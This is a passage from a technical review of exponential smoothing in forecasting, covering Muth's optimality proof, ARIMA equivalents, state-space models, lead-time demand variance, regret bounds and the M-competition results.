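Companies and the US Navy adopted exponential smoothing before forecasters knew which series it forecasts best. In 1960 John Muth, a colleague of Holt's at Carnegie, started from the weights and worked out which series they suit. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that people spend according to their permanent income, and had estimated it with an exponentially weighted average of past incomes. Muth supposed that the logarithm of income has a permanent part, which follows a random walk, and a transitory part, which lasts one period. This is the local level model, where V is the variance of the transitory part and W is the variance of the changes in the permanent part.

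The proof that smoothing is optimal for this series starts from the change between one period and the next:

x(t) − x(t−1) = w(t) + v(t) − v(t−1)

The variance of these changes is W + 2V. Successive changes share one noise term with opposite signs, so their covariance is −V, and changes further apart are uncorrelated. The ARIMA(0,1,1) model, which differences the series once and uses one past error, has the same pattern:

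x(t) − x(t−1) = e(t) − βe(t−1)

Its errors e(t) are uncorrelated, and the two models match when β/(1 + β²) = V/(W + 2V). With V = 100 and W = 5, both sides are 0.488 and β is 0.8. Because e(t+1) is unpredictable, the best forecast of the next observation is x(t) − βe(t). x(t) is the old forecast plus e(t), so the new forecast is the old one plus (1 − β)e(t). This is simple exponential smoothing with α = 1 − β, which is 0.2 in this example, the same as the gain from the Kalman update. No other weighted sum of past observations can have a smaller mean squared error, and if the noise is normal, no other forecast can. The same forecast is best at every horizon, because later changes in the level average zero.

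Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, pointed out that the result was already implicit in Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis. Wold never stated it as a single theorem, but two little-read chapters contain all the steps.

A forecaster can check whether a series is of Muth's type by differencing it. The changes should have an autocorrelation between −0.5 and 0 at a lag of one period and none at longer lags. If the autocorrelation at one period is positive, the ARIMA(0,1,1) model still holds, but α is between 1 and 2, outside the usual range.

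Averaging can produce such a series. Gardner cites work by Rossana and Seater on economic series that are sums or averages of more frequent data. Many of these series look like ARIMA(0,1,1) processes only because averaging has destroyed information about how the original data behaved. For example, if a monthly random walk is averaged into yearly figures, the yearly changes have an autocorrelation of 0.25, and the best α is 1.26. If α is capped at 1, the best available forecast is the latest yearly figure, and the mean squared error is 7 percent higher.

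Muth's proof assumes an infinitely long record. Satchell and Timmermann later derived the best weights for a finite record. According to Gardner, they found that exponential weights remain surprisingly good unless W is exceptionally small compared with V. When W is that small, the best α is so low that the starting value matters for hundreds of periods.

### Series with a trend or a season

The trend methods have ARIMA equivalents too. In the table, d(t) is the change in the series and d₂(t) is the change in d(t).

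| Method | ARIMA model | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple smoothing | (0,1,1) | d(t) = e(t) − (1 − α)e(t−1) |
| Holt | (0,2,2) | d₂(t) = e(t) − (2 − α − αγ)e(t−1) + (1 − α)e(t−2) |
| Double smoothing | (0,2,2) | d₂(t) = e(t) − 2βe(t−1) + β²e(t−2) |
| Damped trend | (1,1,2) | d(t) = φd(t−1) + e(t) − (1 + φ − α − φαγ)e(t−1) + φ(1 − α)e(t−2) |

Each method has the smallest possible mean squared error for the series in its row. Theil and Wage (1964), in *Some Observations on Adaptive Forecasting*, started from a probability model of a changing trend and chose the weights that minimise the squared error. Nerlove and Wage (1964), in *On the Optimality of Adaptive Forecasting*, differenced that series twice to get a stationary series, one whose mean and autocorrelations stay fixed. The standard theory of prediction therefore applies, and it confirms that the trend forecasts are optimal.

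The damped trend method includes simple smoothing, Holt's method and, when α is 1, the ARIMA(1,1,1) model as special cases. Gardner gives this breadth as one reason for the method's good record, since a forecaster who searches for the best constants is also indirectly searching for the right model.

Harrison's *Exponential Smoothing and Short-Term Sales Forecasting* gives a limit of 1.6 percent on how much Brown's single constant increases forecast error, which can be checked with the equations in the table. Suppose Holt's method suits a series best when it corrects the level by 0.3 of each error and the trend by 0.01. The best β for Brown's method is then about 0.86, and its standard error for the next period is 0.6 percent higher than Holt's. With the same constants, its standard error twelve periods ahead is about 4 percent higher, because Brown's method corrects the trend by 0.02 of each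 error instead of 0.01. Harrison's limit applies only to the next period, and the increase in error grows with the horizon.

Methods with additive seasonality, in which the seasonal effect is a number of units, also have ARIMA equivalents. Gardner considers most of these equivalents too complex to identify by Box and Jenkins's procedures. The textbook chapter *ARIMA Models* notes that methods with multiplicative seasonality, such as Winters's, have no ARIMA equivalent.

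Seasonal methods also require carefully chosen constants. For monthly data, Sweet and Archibald found apparently reasonable values between 0 and 1 for which the method no longer discounts the past properly. Archibald also found combinations that give some older observations more weight than recent ones. These problems usually occur when a constant is close to 0 or 1, or when the trend or seasonal constant is larger than the level constant.

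### A series that returns to its mean

Many autocorrelated series stay around a fixed mean instead of wandering like Muth's. In a first-order autoregression, each value x(t), measured from the mean, is a fraction φ of the previous one plus new noise. The autocorrelation is φ at one period, φ² at two and so on. (The damped trend applies φ in the same way to the changes in the series.) The best forecast one period ahead is φx(t), and its mean squared error is 1 − φ² if the series has variance 1.

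To find the error of simple smoothing, add the variance of the next observation to the variance of the level and subtract twice their covariance. For a long record this gives

1 + α[1 + φ(1 − α)]/{(2 − α)[1 − φ(1 − α)]} − 2αφ/[1 − φ(1 − α)]

which simplifies to

2(1 − φ)/{(2 − α)[1 − φ(1 − α)]}

When φ is above 1/3, the error is smallest at α = (3φ − 1)/(2φ). Otherwise the best α is 0, which means forecasting the long-run mean.

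| Autocorrelation φ | Best α | Error with best α | Error with α = 0.2 | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.889 | 0.926 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.395 | 0.617 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.100 | 0.231 | 0.098 |

With the best α, using smoothing when it is the wrong method causes only a modest loss of accuracy if autocorrelation is positive. Above φ = 1/3, its mean squared error is 8φ/(1 + φ)³ times the smallest possible. This ratio peaks at φ = 0.5, where the mean squared error is 18.5 percent above the minimum and the standard error is 9 percent above. With negative autocorrelation, the loss has no upper limit. At φ = −0.8, even the best α gives 2.8 times the smallest possible mean squared error.

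Cox's *Prediction by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages and Related Methods* (1961) made the same comparison and also found a threshold below which smoothing can't predict the local movements of the series. Cox concluded that the choice of constant "is not critical", which is true near the best value, but the choice does matter if a firm sets the constant by habit. At φ = 0.8, any α from 0.6 to 1 gives an error within 7 percent of the best, while the traditional 0.2 gives one 56 percent above it.

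Smoothing is less accurate at longer horizons because its forecast stays at the current level while the series returns to its mean. The next table uses φ = 0.8 and α = 0.875, the best α for forecasting one period ahead. Forecasting the mean gives an error of 1.0 at every horizon.

| Periods ahead | Simple smoothing | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.395 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.706 | 0.590 |
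| 3 | 0.955 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 1.154 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 1.313 | 0.893 |

When φ = 0.8, smoothing forecasts less accurately than the long-run mean at four or more periods ahead, whatever the value of α. In general, some α can beat the mean at horizon h only if φ^h is greater than (1 + φ)/4.

Johnston and Boylan argued in 1994 that α should not exceed 0.5 in simple smoothing, partly because forecasts from a larger α are unsafe beyond one period. Gardner objected that the best α for many series is above 0.5. The autoregression supports the warning about horizons. However, a high α can also come from a random walk, for which the latest value is the best forecast at every horizon, and the fitted α alone doesn't distinguish between the two processes.

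Noise in the data mostly favours smoothing. Suppose we observe an autoregression with φ = 0.95 and variance 1, but each observation also contains independent noise with variance 1. The smallest possible mean squared error one period ahead is 1.312. Simple smoothing achieves 1.340 with α = 0.23 and 1.343 with α = 0.2, both just over 2 percent above the minimum. Smoothing can also forecast better than the mean up to 13 periods ahead. A slow autoregression observed with noise is hard to distinguish from Muth's random walk, and the traditional small smoothing constants suit both.

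In *Exponential Smoothing as a Special Case of a Linear Stochastic System*, Pandit and Wu (1974) gave a similar explanation for the method's success in business, economics and quality control. They considered a feedback system observed at regular intervals. If one of its two responses to a disturbance fades very slowly and the other fades almost at once, the observations approach the ARIMA(0,1,1) pattern. They illustrated this with IBM share prices and measurements from an automatic screw machine.

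Adding a trend to the method can increase the error when the series has none. Cohen (1963), in *A Note on Exponential Smoothing and Autocorrelated Inputs*, warned that correcting for one component affects the response to the others and may raise the total error. With β = 0.8, moving from simple to double smoothing raises the error from 1.11 to 1.30 if the observations are independent and from 0.93 to 1.00 if φ = 0.5, but lowers it from 0.62 to 0.57 if φ = 0.8. The series still has no trend in the last case, but simple smoothing with α = 0.2 reacts too little to each error, and double smoothing reacts more strongly.

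### When the forecaster has the wrong model

The autoregression shows what happens when a forecaster smooths a series with a fixed mean. The opposite mistake is to assume a fixed mean when the level wanders. Bossons (1966), in *The Effects of Parameter Misspecification and Non-Stationarity*, measured the effect of both mistakes with a "blowup factor", the increase in the variance of the forecast errors. According to Gardner, Bossons found that simple smoothing is generally insensitive to such mistakes, especially to a false belief that the series is stationary.

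Smoothing a positively autocorrelated series with a fixed mean gives a squared error at long horizons that is at most twice that of forecasting the mean. But if the level is a random walk, the error from forecasting a fixed mean grows without limit as the level moves away from it. A firm that can't tell which kind of series it has therefore has a good reason to smooth, particularly for short horizons.

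Davies (1977), in *Model Misspecification in Time Series Analysis*, studied how often ARIMA modelling goes wrong and with what consequences. He noted that forecasters generally considered all but the simplest models almost impossible to identify from fewer than 45 to 50 observations, and he expected wrong choices to be fairly common even with 50 to 100. The usual test for a wrong model adds up the squared autocorrelations of the model's errors. Davies's simulations showed that both common versions of this test were rather weak at detecting wrong models.

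One of his simulations shows why the errors of a fitted model can be misleading. He generated 1,000 series of 50 independent observations and fitted a first-order autoregression to each, although the true coefficient was zero. He then compared the errors with those from another 1,000 series to which he had fitted nothing. At a lag of one period, the variance of the error autocorrelations in the fitted series was about 4 percent of that in the unfitted series. Fitting had removed chance autocorrelation from each sample, so the errors appeared less autocorrelated than those of the true model.

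Davies also found that autoregressions, even with many past values, can forecast some simple processes badly. Muth's series is an easy case to calculate. With α = 0.2, an autoregression that predicts the next change from the last one alone has a squared error 25 percent above that of smoothing. Using two past changes reduces the excess to 13 percent, and using four to 4 percent. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the best coefficients. Estimating four coefficients from a short record would add further error, while simple smoothing needs only one constant.

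Rob Hyndman's 2001 simulation, which Gardner describes, accounted for the forecast error added by having to choose a model. Hyndman generated series from an ARIMA(0,1,1) process. The candidate models were ARIMA(0,1,1), ARIMA(1,1,0) and ARIMA(1,1,1), each with or without a constant. For each series he chose the model with the lowest value of Akaike's information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for extra coefficients. This often led him to reject the true model, and the chosen models had significantly larger squared errors than simple smoothing. The gap widened when the noise was not normal.

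Hyndman's design favoured smoothing because the data came from the one process for which smoothing is optimal. The result measures how much accuracy a forecaster loses by searching among more models than necessary. A search that included the right model could improve accuracy more on the autoregression with φ = 0.8, especially at long horizons.

Chen's 1997 simulation tested robustness more directly. It applied the Holt-Winters method with additive seasonality to data from different processes, and forecast accuracy did not depend much on the process. Gardner thinks the conclusion probably extends to the other additive seasonal methods, which Chen did not test. But good results on simulated series may not carry over to real ones. Meade's rule for choosing a forecasting method consistently selected the best one when the series came from known processes, but did less well on series from a forecasting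 competition.

### One random term instead of two

Muth's model has two random terms, and a forecaster never observes either of them separately. Keith Ord, Anne Koehler and Ralph Snyder proposed a different basis in 1997, building on earlier work by Snyder. In their single-error state-space models, one random term drives both the observation and the hidden level:

x(t) = ℓ(t−1) + e(t)

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1) + αe(t)

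The second line is the error-correction form of simple smoothing, with the true level ℓ in place of its estimate. Since x(t) = ℓ(t) + (1 − α)e(t), a fixed share α of each error e(t) changes the level permanently and the rest disappears after one period. *A Prediction Error Decomposition Principle* derives the usual limits on the smoothing constants, including those for trend and season, from this division into permanent and temporary parts.

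The error can also be proportional to the level:

x(t) = ℓ(t−1)[1 + e(t)]

ℓ(t) = ℓ(t−1)[1 + αe(t)]

Substituting the first line into the second gives the same smoothing rule, so for a given α the point forecasts are unchanged, but their standard error is now proportional to the level. If e(t) has a standard deviation of 10 percent, the standard error of the next forecast is 10 units at a level of 100 and 30 units at a level of 300. In practice the point forecasts usually differ too, because fitting the proportional version minimises relative errors, which gives a different α.

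In 2002 Hyndman and colleagues extended the idea to twelve smoothing methods, each with either additive or multiplicative error, which makes 24 models. The twelve include the multiplicative seasonal methods, for which nobody had found a model with several random terms.

When Gardner published his first review in 1985, many statisticians dismissed exponential smoothing as a special case of ARIMA modelling or as a rule of thumb with no statistical basis. Twenty years later he argued that the relationship was the reverse, because the single-error models form a broader class than ARIMA.

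The additive smoothing methods are special cases of ARIMA, as the table of equivalents shows, but the multiplicative ones are not. The ordinary smoothing methods also leave out much of ARIMA, including the first-order autoregression, so neither side is quite right about the methods people use. Gardner's claim is true of the general single-error model, which can represent any ARIMA process if the forecaster is free to choose its equations, but not of the 24 models. Being a special case is not a defect if the method fits the data.

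Johnston made a different objection in 2000, arguing that the single-error version of simple smoothing is only an estimation procedure written as if it were a model. Snyder, Koehler and Ord replied that the single-error and two-error models are both special cases of a more general state-space model. For additive simple smoothing with α between 0 and 1, the data can't distinguish the two versions, because both imply the same autocorrelations.

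Snyder and colleagues also used simulation to test whether the form of the error matters for stock control. They generated demand with proportional errors and no trend or season, then applied simple smoothing with each kind of error. Although this design favoured the proportional version, the two gave very similar stock levels and met a similar share of demand from stock, except after a large jump in the series. Gardner likewise found no convincing evidence that the form of the error makes a practical difference when choosing models for real series.

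### Brown's curves as a description of the data

Brown instead worked out the uncertainty of his forecasts by assuming that the data follow a fixed curve plus independent noise, at least over a recent stretch. In *On exponential smoothing and the assumption of deterministic trend plus white noise* (1989), Paul Newbold and Theodore Bos called this assumption implausible and unsupported by evidence, and argued that it had led to misconceptions about forecasts from exponential smoothing.

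If a straight line held for the whole record, ordinary least squares, which weights all observations equally, would forecast better than any discounted fit. A forecaster discounts older data because the line changes, but Brown's variance formulas leave out future changes.

The omission matters most at long horizons. With double smoothing at β = 0.8, the standard error of a forecast twelve periods ahead is 1.3 times the one-period standard error if the line stays fixed, but 2.3 times if the series follows the ARIMA(0,2,2) process for which double smoothing is optimal. A firm that used the 1.3 ratio for a series following that process would make its twelve-period forecast ranges 43 percent too narrow.

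Gardner, whose work Newbold and Bos had criticized, replied that they claimed "any amount" of evidence supported them but cited none, and that he had found none in the literature he reviewed. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that the assumption is true. Ledolter and Box had already given at least one counterexample, in which Brown's quadratic for IBM's share price left strongly autocorrelated errors. Independent noise around a well-fitted curve would not leave such errors. Newbold and Bos's criticism does not affect the point forecasts, because double smoothing can be justified by its ARIMA model without assuming a fixed line.

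### Demand over a lead time

A stock controller usually needs to forecast the total demand until the next delivery arrives. If delivery takes m periods, this is the sum of the next m observations. Brown estimated the standard deviation of the error in this total as s√m, where s is the standard deviation of the forecast error for one period. The formula would be right if the m errors were independent, but they are correlated because all m forecasts use the same estimated level.

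In the single-error model, a surprise in the first period of the lead time adds e(1) to demand in that period and αe(1) to demand in each later one. Over the whole lead time it contributes [1 + α(m − 1)]e(1). The surprise in the second period contributes [1 + α(m − 2)]e(2), and so on until the last, which contributes only itself. The variance of the total is therefore

s²[1 + (1 + α)² + (1 + 2α)² + … + (1 + (m − 1)α)²]

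which adds up to

s²{m + αm(m − 1)[1 + α(2m − 1)/6]}

Johnston and Harrison derived this result in 1986 from a model with several random terms, and Snyder and colleagues derived it again from the single-error model in 1999. With α = 0.2, the standard deviations, in multiples of s, are as follows.

| Lead time | Brown's formula | Correct value | Correct value ÷ Brown's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
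| 6 periods | 2.45 | 3.77 | 1.54 |

Gardner gives the formula correctly in his draft review but greatly overstates its effect. He says the correct standard deviation is more than twice Brown's for two periods and almost four times Brown's for six. The correct figure for six periods, 3.77, is almost four times s, the error for a single period, so he may have compared it with s instead of with Brown's figure.

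The true difference is still large enough to matter. Suppose s is 11.2 units and delivery takes six months. A firm that wants a 5 percent risk of running out would hold a safety stock of 45 units if it used Brown's formula, but it needs 69. With 45 units, the actual risk is 14 percent.

The formula fails even under Brown's assumption of a constant level with independent noise, because any error in the estimated level is repeated in every period of the lead time. For α = 0.2 and a lead time of six periods, the correct multiple is 3.0 instead of the formula's 2.45.

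Forecasters have also used s√m for demand in a single month m months ahead, but this gives too wide a range unless the series is a pure random walk. The correct multiple of s for simple smoothing is √[1 + (m − 1)α²]. With α = 0.2 and m = 6, the multiple is 1.10, so s√m makes the range more than twice as wide as it should be.

### Guarantees without a probability model

All these results depend on how the data arise. Some machine learning researchers instead study how badly a forecaster can do on any sequence of numbers, even one chosen by an opponent. They measure performance by regret, the forecaster's total loss minus the loss of a comparison forecast chosen with hindsight. Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2024) proved a regret bound for a relative of Brown's method in *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting*.

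In their setting, the forecaster sees the current values of some outside variables, predicts the next observation and then incurs a loss of half the squared error. A version of undiscounted least squares called the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster is optimal when compared with a regression with fixed coefficients. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of periods. But it can do very badly compared with a regression whose coefficients change.

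Suppose a series is −1 for 100 periods and then +1 for another 100. An average of all past observations recovers slowly from the jump and accumulates a loss of about 101 over the second half. Simple smoothing with β = 0.8 has a loss of 5.6 over the same period. Doubling the length of both halves doubles the loss from the average but leaves the loss from smoothing unchanged.

Jacobsen and Cutkosky added a discount factor and a "hint", a provisional guess at the next observation. With a constant as the only variable and a long record, the forecast becomes

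(1 − β) × hint + β × exponentially weighted average

If the forecaster uses its own forecast as the hint, the two terms combine into simple exponential smoothing.

The part of the regret bound that depends on β has two terms that pull in opposite directions:

ηP + (d/2η) × (sum of squared errors of the hints), where η = β/(1 − β)

Here d is the number of coefficients, and P measures how much changes in the comparison alter its errors on recent data. The quantity η is also the average age of the data in simple smoothing. A longer memory increases the part of the bound due to changes but reduces the part due to noise. The bound is smallest when η is proportional to the square root of the noise term divided by P. The rule for Muth's random walk is similar, with a best average age of √(βV/W). Even without a probability model, the calculation favours a long memory for noisy data and a short one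 for data that change quickly.

With the best β, the regret is at most of the order of d log T or √(dPT), whichever is larger, where T is the number of periods. Jacobsen and Cutkosky also constructed sequences on which no forecaster can do better, apart from constant factors. Choosing the best β in advance would require knowing the future, so they run several forecasters with different discount factors and combine them, giving more weight to those that have done well and limiting extreme forecasts. For one coefficient and 1,000 periods, doubling η at each step requires only ten factors between 0.667 and 0.999, plus a forecaster that uses the hint alone. The combined forecast has a regret bound of the same order as that of the best single factor.

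A further version covers every stretch of the record at once, so good forecasts over a long quiet period can't offset poor ones after a change. It starts new forecasters at regular intervals, and the number running at once grows with the square of log T.

These guarantees are of limited use to a firm choosing a forecasting method. They hold for the worst possible sequence and leave out constant factors, so they don't give the error to expect on next month's sales. Low regret can also be measured against a poor comparison. For the autoregression with φ = 0.8, a level that stays constant between occasional changes is such a comparison, and a method with low regret against it would still forecast less accurately five periods ahead than the mean. If the previous observation is one of the outside variables, the comparison includes the autoregression itself, and the forecaster can learn to make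 forecasts that return to the mean.

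## Forecasting competitions

Proofs and simulations start from a chosen process, but nobody knows the process behind a real sales series, so researchers also compare methods by forecasting many real series and measuring the errors. In a forecasting competition, the organiser collects the series, withholds the last observations of each, and scores all entrants' forecasts of those observations in the same way. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the first large competition, in which entrants forecast the last 6 observations of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly series and the last 18 of each monthly series.

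Because the organiser hides these observations, forecasters cannot use them to choose parameters, the hindsight that made Winters's best constants and Ameen's best discount factors look more accurate. The results still depend on how the organiser measures error. The usual measure is the absolute error as a percentage of the actual value, averaged over series and horizons. A few series with very small values can dominate this average, so organisers often also report the median percentage error and each method's average rank. The mean squared error gives extra weight to large errors, but also to series with large values.

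A competition measures average accuracy over the mix of series its organiser has collected. Organisers usually sort the series by source and frequency, not by autocorrelation. Suppose four-fifths of the series are random walks with noise, like Muth's, and the rest are mean-reverting first-order autoregressions with φ = 0.8. Simple smoothing is the best method for the first group but does poorly on the second at longer horizons. Smoothing would come out ahead on average, and someone with a mean-reverting series could not learn of this weakness from the average.

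### Box–Jenkins modelling against automatic smoothing

Competitions grew out of a dispute in the 1970s about whether forecasting needs an analyst. In Box and Jenkins's procedure, an analyst studies the autocorrelations of a series, chooses an ARIMA model, estimates its coefficients and checks whether the errors are still autocorrelated. With exponential smoothing, a computer can forecast thousands of series without anyone looking at them.

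Ledolter and Box considered automation a weakness because it "discourages the use of the human mind" where judgment could help. They proved that Brown's forecasts have the smallest mean squared error only if the series belongs to a narrow family of ARIMA models, in which the fitting functions and β determine every coefficient. They found no reason to expect such series to be more common than others. They argued that the data should determine the model, and their IBM example showed how badly a poorly chosen curve could forecast.

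According to Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, the first serious comparison of forecasting methods was probably David Reid's doctoral work at the University of Nottingham in 1969. Paul Newbold and Clive Granger built on it in 1974 with a study of 106 series, whose results favoured Box–Jenkins modelling, mainly at short horizons. In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series and found that simple methods were at least as accurate as more complex ones.

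Makridakis presented this result to the Royal Statistical Society in London. In Foresight's *M4 Competition*, he recalls that well-known statisticians said he and Hibon got it because they did not know how to use the sophisticated methods. The objection was reasonable, since two experienced analysts can choose different ARIMA models for the same series, and the obvious way to answer it was to let experts run their own methods. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) don't count the 1974 and 1979 studies as competitions, because the researchers produced all the forecasts themselves.

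### The 1982 competition

In the M-competition, named after Makridakis, seven experts ran 24 methods on up to 1,001 series. The series came from firms, industries, national accounts and population statistics; 617 were monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly. The organisers chose them for variety rather than drawing a random sample.

The Box–Jenkins procedure took more than an hour per series, so Allan Andersen of the University of Sydney applied it to only 111 of the 1,001 series, every ninth one starting from the fourth. Most other methods ran on all 1,001 without human help.

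The entries included simple smoothing and Brown's linear and quadratic methods, as well as the later dynamic linear model of Harrison and Stevens, listed as "Bayesian forecasting". Robert Fildes of Manchester Business School ran this model with a program that Stevens had written, and spent about five minutes setting it up for each series.

The Bayesian program worked with the logarithms of level, trend and season. In every period it assigned probabilities to four possibilities: no unusual change, a jump in level, a change of slope or a single outlier. It initially gave no unusual change by far the highest probability and revised the probabilities as data arrived. The competition tested the dynamic linear model with variances set in advance for each possibility, because Ameen and Harrison had not yet published the discount factors that later made the model easier to use.

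For simple smoothing, the organisers divided each observation by a seasonal index, smoothed the adjusted series, and then multiplied the forecasts by the index. The next table compares three methods with this version of simple smoothing by difference in average rank. A positive number means that the method ranked better. Micro series describe firms, and macro series describe national economies.

| Series | Holt, 1,001 series | Bayesian entry, 1,001 series | Box–Jenkins, 111 series |
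|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.01 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Yearly | 1.04 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| Quarterly | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.39 |
| Monthly | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.06 |
| Micro | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| Macro | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

In the first row, the choice of method seems hardly to matter, partly because series with more forecasts counted for more. Each monthly series required 18 forecasts and each yearly one only 6, so monthly series supplied 80 percent of the total. If every series had counted equally, Holt's method would have finished 0.15 of a place ahead of simple smoothing instead of level with it.

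In the other rows, simple smoothing is at a disadvantage on yearly series, which often have strong trends that it ignores. This disadvantage grew with the forecast horizon. Monthly series and firms' data are noisier, and estimating a trend made forecasts of them slightly worse on balance. All of Holt's differences in these groups are statistically significant, as are the Bayesian entry's except on quarterly series. None of the Box–Jenkins differences is significant, which is unsurprising with only 111 series. On the yearly series among those 111, Holt's method was 2.22 places better than simple smoothing, about twice the Box–Jenkins lead.

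A method's average rank did not always match the size of its errors. Makridakis and colleagues found that Box–Jenkins and the Bayesian entry did about as well as simple smoothing on yearly data, although both have better average ranks in the table. A method can be more accurate on most series and lose that advantage through a few large errors. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that Box–Jenkins and the Bayesian entry projected trends too far.

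The best method also changed with the horizon. Simple smoothing, Brown's linear method, Holt's method and Holt-Winters all did well one and two periods ahead. The three methods with a trend still did well three to six periods ahead, as did an autoregressive method by Emanuel Parzen. From seven periods on, a commercial system by Rudolf Lewandowski was the most accurate. It usually let the trend fade as the horizon lengthened.

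*Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983) collects comments on these results from seven outside experts and replies from seven of the nine original authors. Gardner, one of the outside experts, compared Holt's method with Brown's linear method. Holt's method had the lower median percentage error on both the full set and the smaller set of 111 series. It also had the lower mean squared error on the smaller set, but Brown's had the lower mean squared error on the full set. Holt's second smoothing constant helped a little, as Harrison's calculations would suggest.

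Quadratic smoothing was among the worst methods when Robert McLaughlin, a forecasting practitioner, compared forecasts of 68 monthly series over horizons of 1 to 12 months. Its average error was 20.4 percent, compared with 20.0 percent for repeating the latest figure. A quadratic fitted to noisy data bends with the latest observations, and projecting that bend a year ahead magnifies the error.

McLaughlin also found that most of the successful methods' apparent advantage came from accounting for seasonality. The best of the 15 models he compared reduced the 20 percent error by 38 percent, but only six models were still more accurate than the benchmark after he removed the seasonal pattern from it as well.

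### What the critics disputed

The Bayesian entry had the lowest mean squared error of all the methods on both sets of series. Gardner took this as evidence that it avoided large errors, but mean squared error can't show that because it depends on the units of each series. An error of 5 percent adds 25 to the total if the series is near 100 and 2.5 billion if it is near 1,000,000, so a handful of series recorded in large numbers decided the result. Fildes, who had submitted the Bayesian entry, repeated the comparison using the geometric mean of the squared errors, which does not depend on units, and found that his entry no longer beat exponential smoothing. He had expected it to do better, and concluded that forecasters should not adopt its preset values automatically.

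Andersen also used a geometric mean for one-period forecasts of the quarterly and monthly series. On this measure the complex methods, particularly Box–Jenkins, were slightly more accurate at short horizons, as Newbold and Granger had found. At longer horizons the choice of method made little difference to accuracy.

Newbold objected to the whole design. He argued that practitioners look at a graph of the data and think about the business before they forecast, so a contest between automatic programs compares methods that nobody should use that way. He wanted detailed case studies instead. Fildes replied that a firm with thousands of products to forecast each week must automate, and that such applications are typical. Newbold's criticism is more convincing for a government forecasting revenue from one tax than for the warehouses that Brown wrote for.

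In his earlier study, Newbold had wondered how an ARIMA model could forecast much worse than exponential smoothing when the smoothing method was itself an ARIMA model that the analyst could have chosen. Often an outlier had distorted the autocorrelations and led the analyst to the wrong model. Hyndman's later simulation showed that ordinary sampling error can also lead to the wrong model.

David Pack, a Box–Jenkins forecaster at Union Carbide, pointed out that the competition's forecasts for each series all started from a single date, and that errors at different horizons from the same date are strongly correlated. Eighteen monthly forecasts therefore contain much less information than eighteen independent ones. Pack took Box and Jenkins's model of the airline passengers and forecast the next twelve months from seven successive starting months. The largest mean squared error was 2.4 times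 the smallest, although neither the model nor the series had changed.

Using many series reduced this problem but did not remove it. Robert Carbone, who had entered an automatic method called AEP, and Andersen repeated the one-period forecasts from every date in the hidden part of the 111 series. This gave 1,528 errors for each method instead of 111.

| Average percentage error, one period ahead | Box–Jenkins | AEP |
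|---|---|---|
| One starting date | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| All starting dates | 9.8 | 10.2 |

Carbone rightly considered the changes minor, but they reverse the order of the two methods. Differences of half a percentage point on 111 series are too small to show which method is more accurate.

The best α for an autoregression depends on the horizon, so the competition's organisers refitted Holt's method separately for each horizon from 1 to 18. The forecasts were not significantly more accurate than those from constants fitted for forecasting one period ahead. Longer records did not clearly improve accuracy either, as one would expect if data become less useful with age.

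A simple average of the forecasts from six methods, five of them forms of exponential smoothing, had a better average rank and percentage error than any of the six alone. Weighting the six by their past errors worked less well. Gardner was unconvinced, because Holt's method matched the combined forecast on median error and beat it on squared error without requiring six programs.

### The record of the damped trend

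Based on the success of Lewandowski's system, Armstrong and Lusk hypothesized that forecasts would become more accurate if the trend shrank as the horizon lengthened. Two years later, Gardner and McKenzie published the damped trend method, which does this with one additional constant.

They tested it on the same 1,001 series that they had drawn the idea from, so the first result below did not come from a fully blind test. The M3 competition, which Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000, provided 3,003 new series, compared with 29 in M2 in 1993. Gardner applied the damped trend to every series, after seasonal adjustment where needed, and compared its forecasts with those from the state-space models of Hyndman and colleagues. Their program fits all the models that might suit a series and keeps the one with the best value of Akaike's criterion.

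| Series | Damped trend, average error | Selected state-space model, average error |
|---|---|---|
| First competition, all 1,001 | 16.2% | 17.6% |
| M3, 645 annual | 17.2% | 18.5% |
| M3, 756 quarterly | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| M3, 1,428 monthly | 14.6% | 14.5% |

The M3 rows use a symmetric percentage error, which divides the error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, so they are not comparable with the first row. If sales are 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 both have a symmetric error of 67 percent, but ordinary errors of 50 and 100 percent.

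Most of the damped trend's advantage in the first competition came at long horizons. Two periods ahead, the damped trend and the selected models both had an average error of 10.8 percent. Eighteen months ahead, the average error was 21.7 percent for the damped trend and 29.0 percent for the selected models. On M3's monthly series, the selected models' average error was 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points lower at each of the first six months, and equal or slightly higher at the later horizons that Gardner lists.

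Using one method for every series can beat choosing a method for each, because the choice has to be made from a short, noisy record, and mistakenly choosing an undamped trend can cause large errors at long horizons. A forecaster who uses the damped trend, which includes simple smoothing and Holt's method as special cases, makes that mistake less often. Fildes concluded from M3 that the damped trend was difficult to beat when a forecaster wants one method for a whole collection of series. Selecting a method for each series might do better, but he saw no clear way to do it.

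Earlier attempts to select methods support his view. Tashman and Kruk tried three selection procedures on 103 annual series and the 29 series from M2. The procedures often selected different methods, and the damped trend did better on series with strong trends than on those for which the procedures selected it. A rule by Gardner and McKenzie was more successful. It selected a simpler method for about 40 percent of the series in the first competition and was slightly more accurate than using a damped trend for every series, which shows that many series don't need one.

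A method could forecast the average well and still give poor ranges. Hyndman and colleagues tested their forecast ranges on data from the first competition and M3 and found them too narrow. A firm that used these ranges to set its safety stock would have run out more often than planned.

### Theta, or simple smoothing with drift

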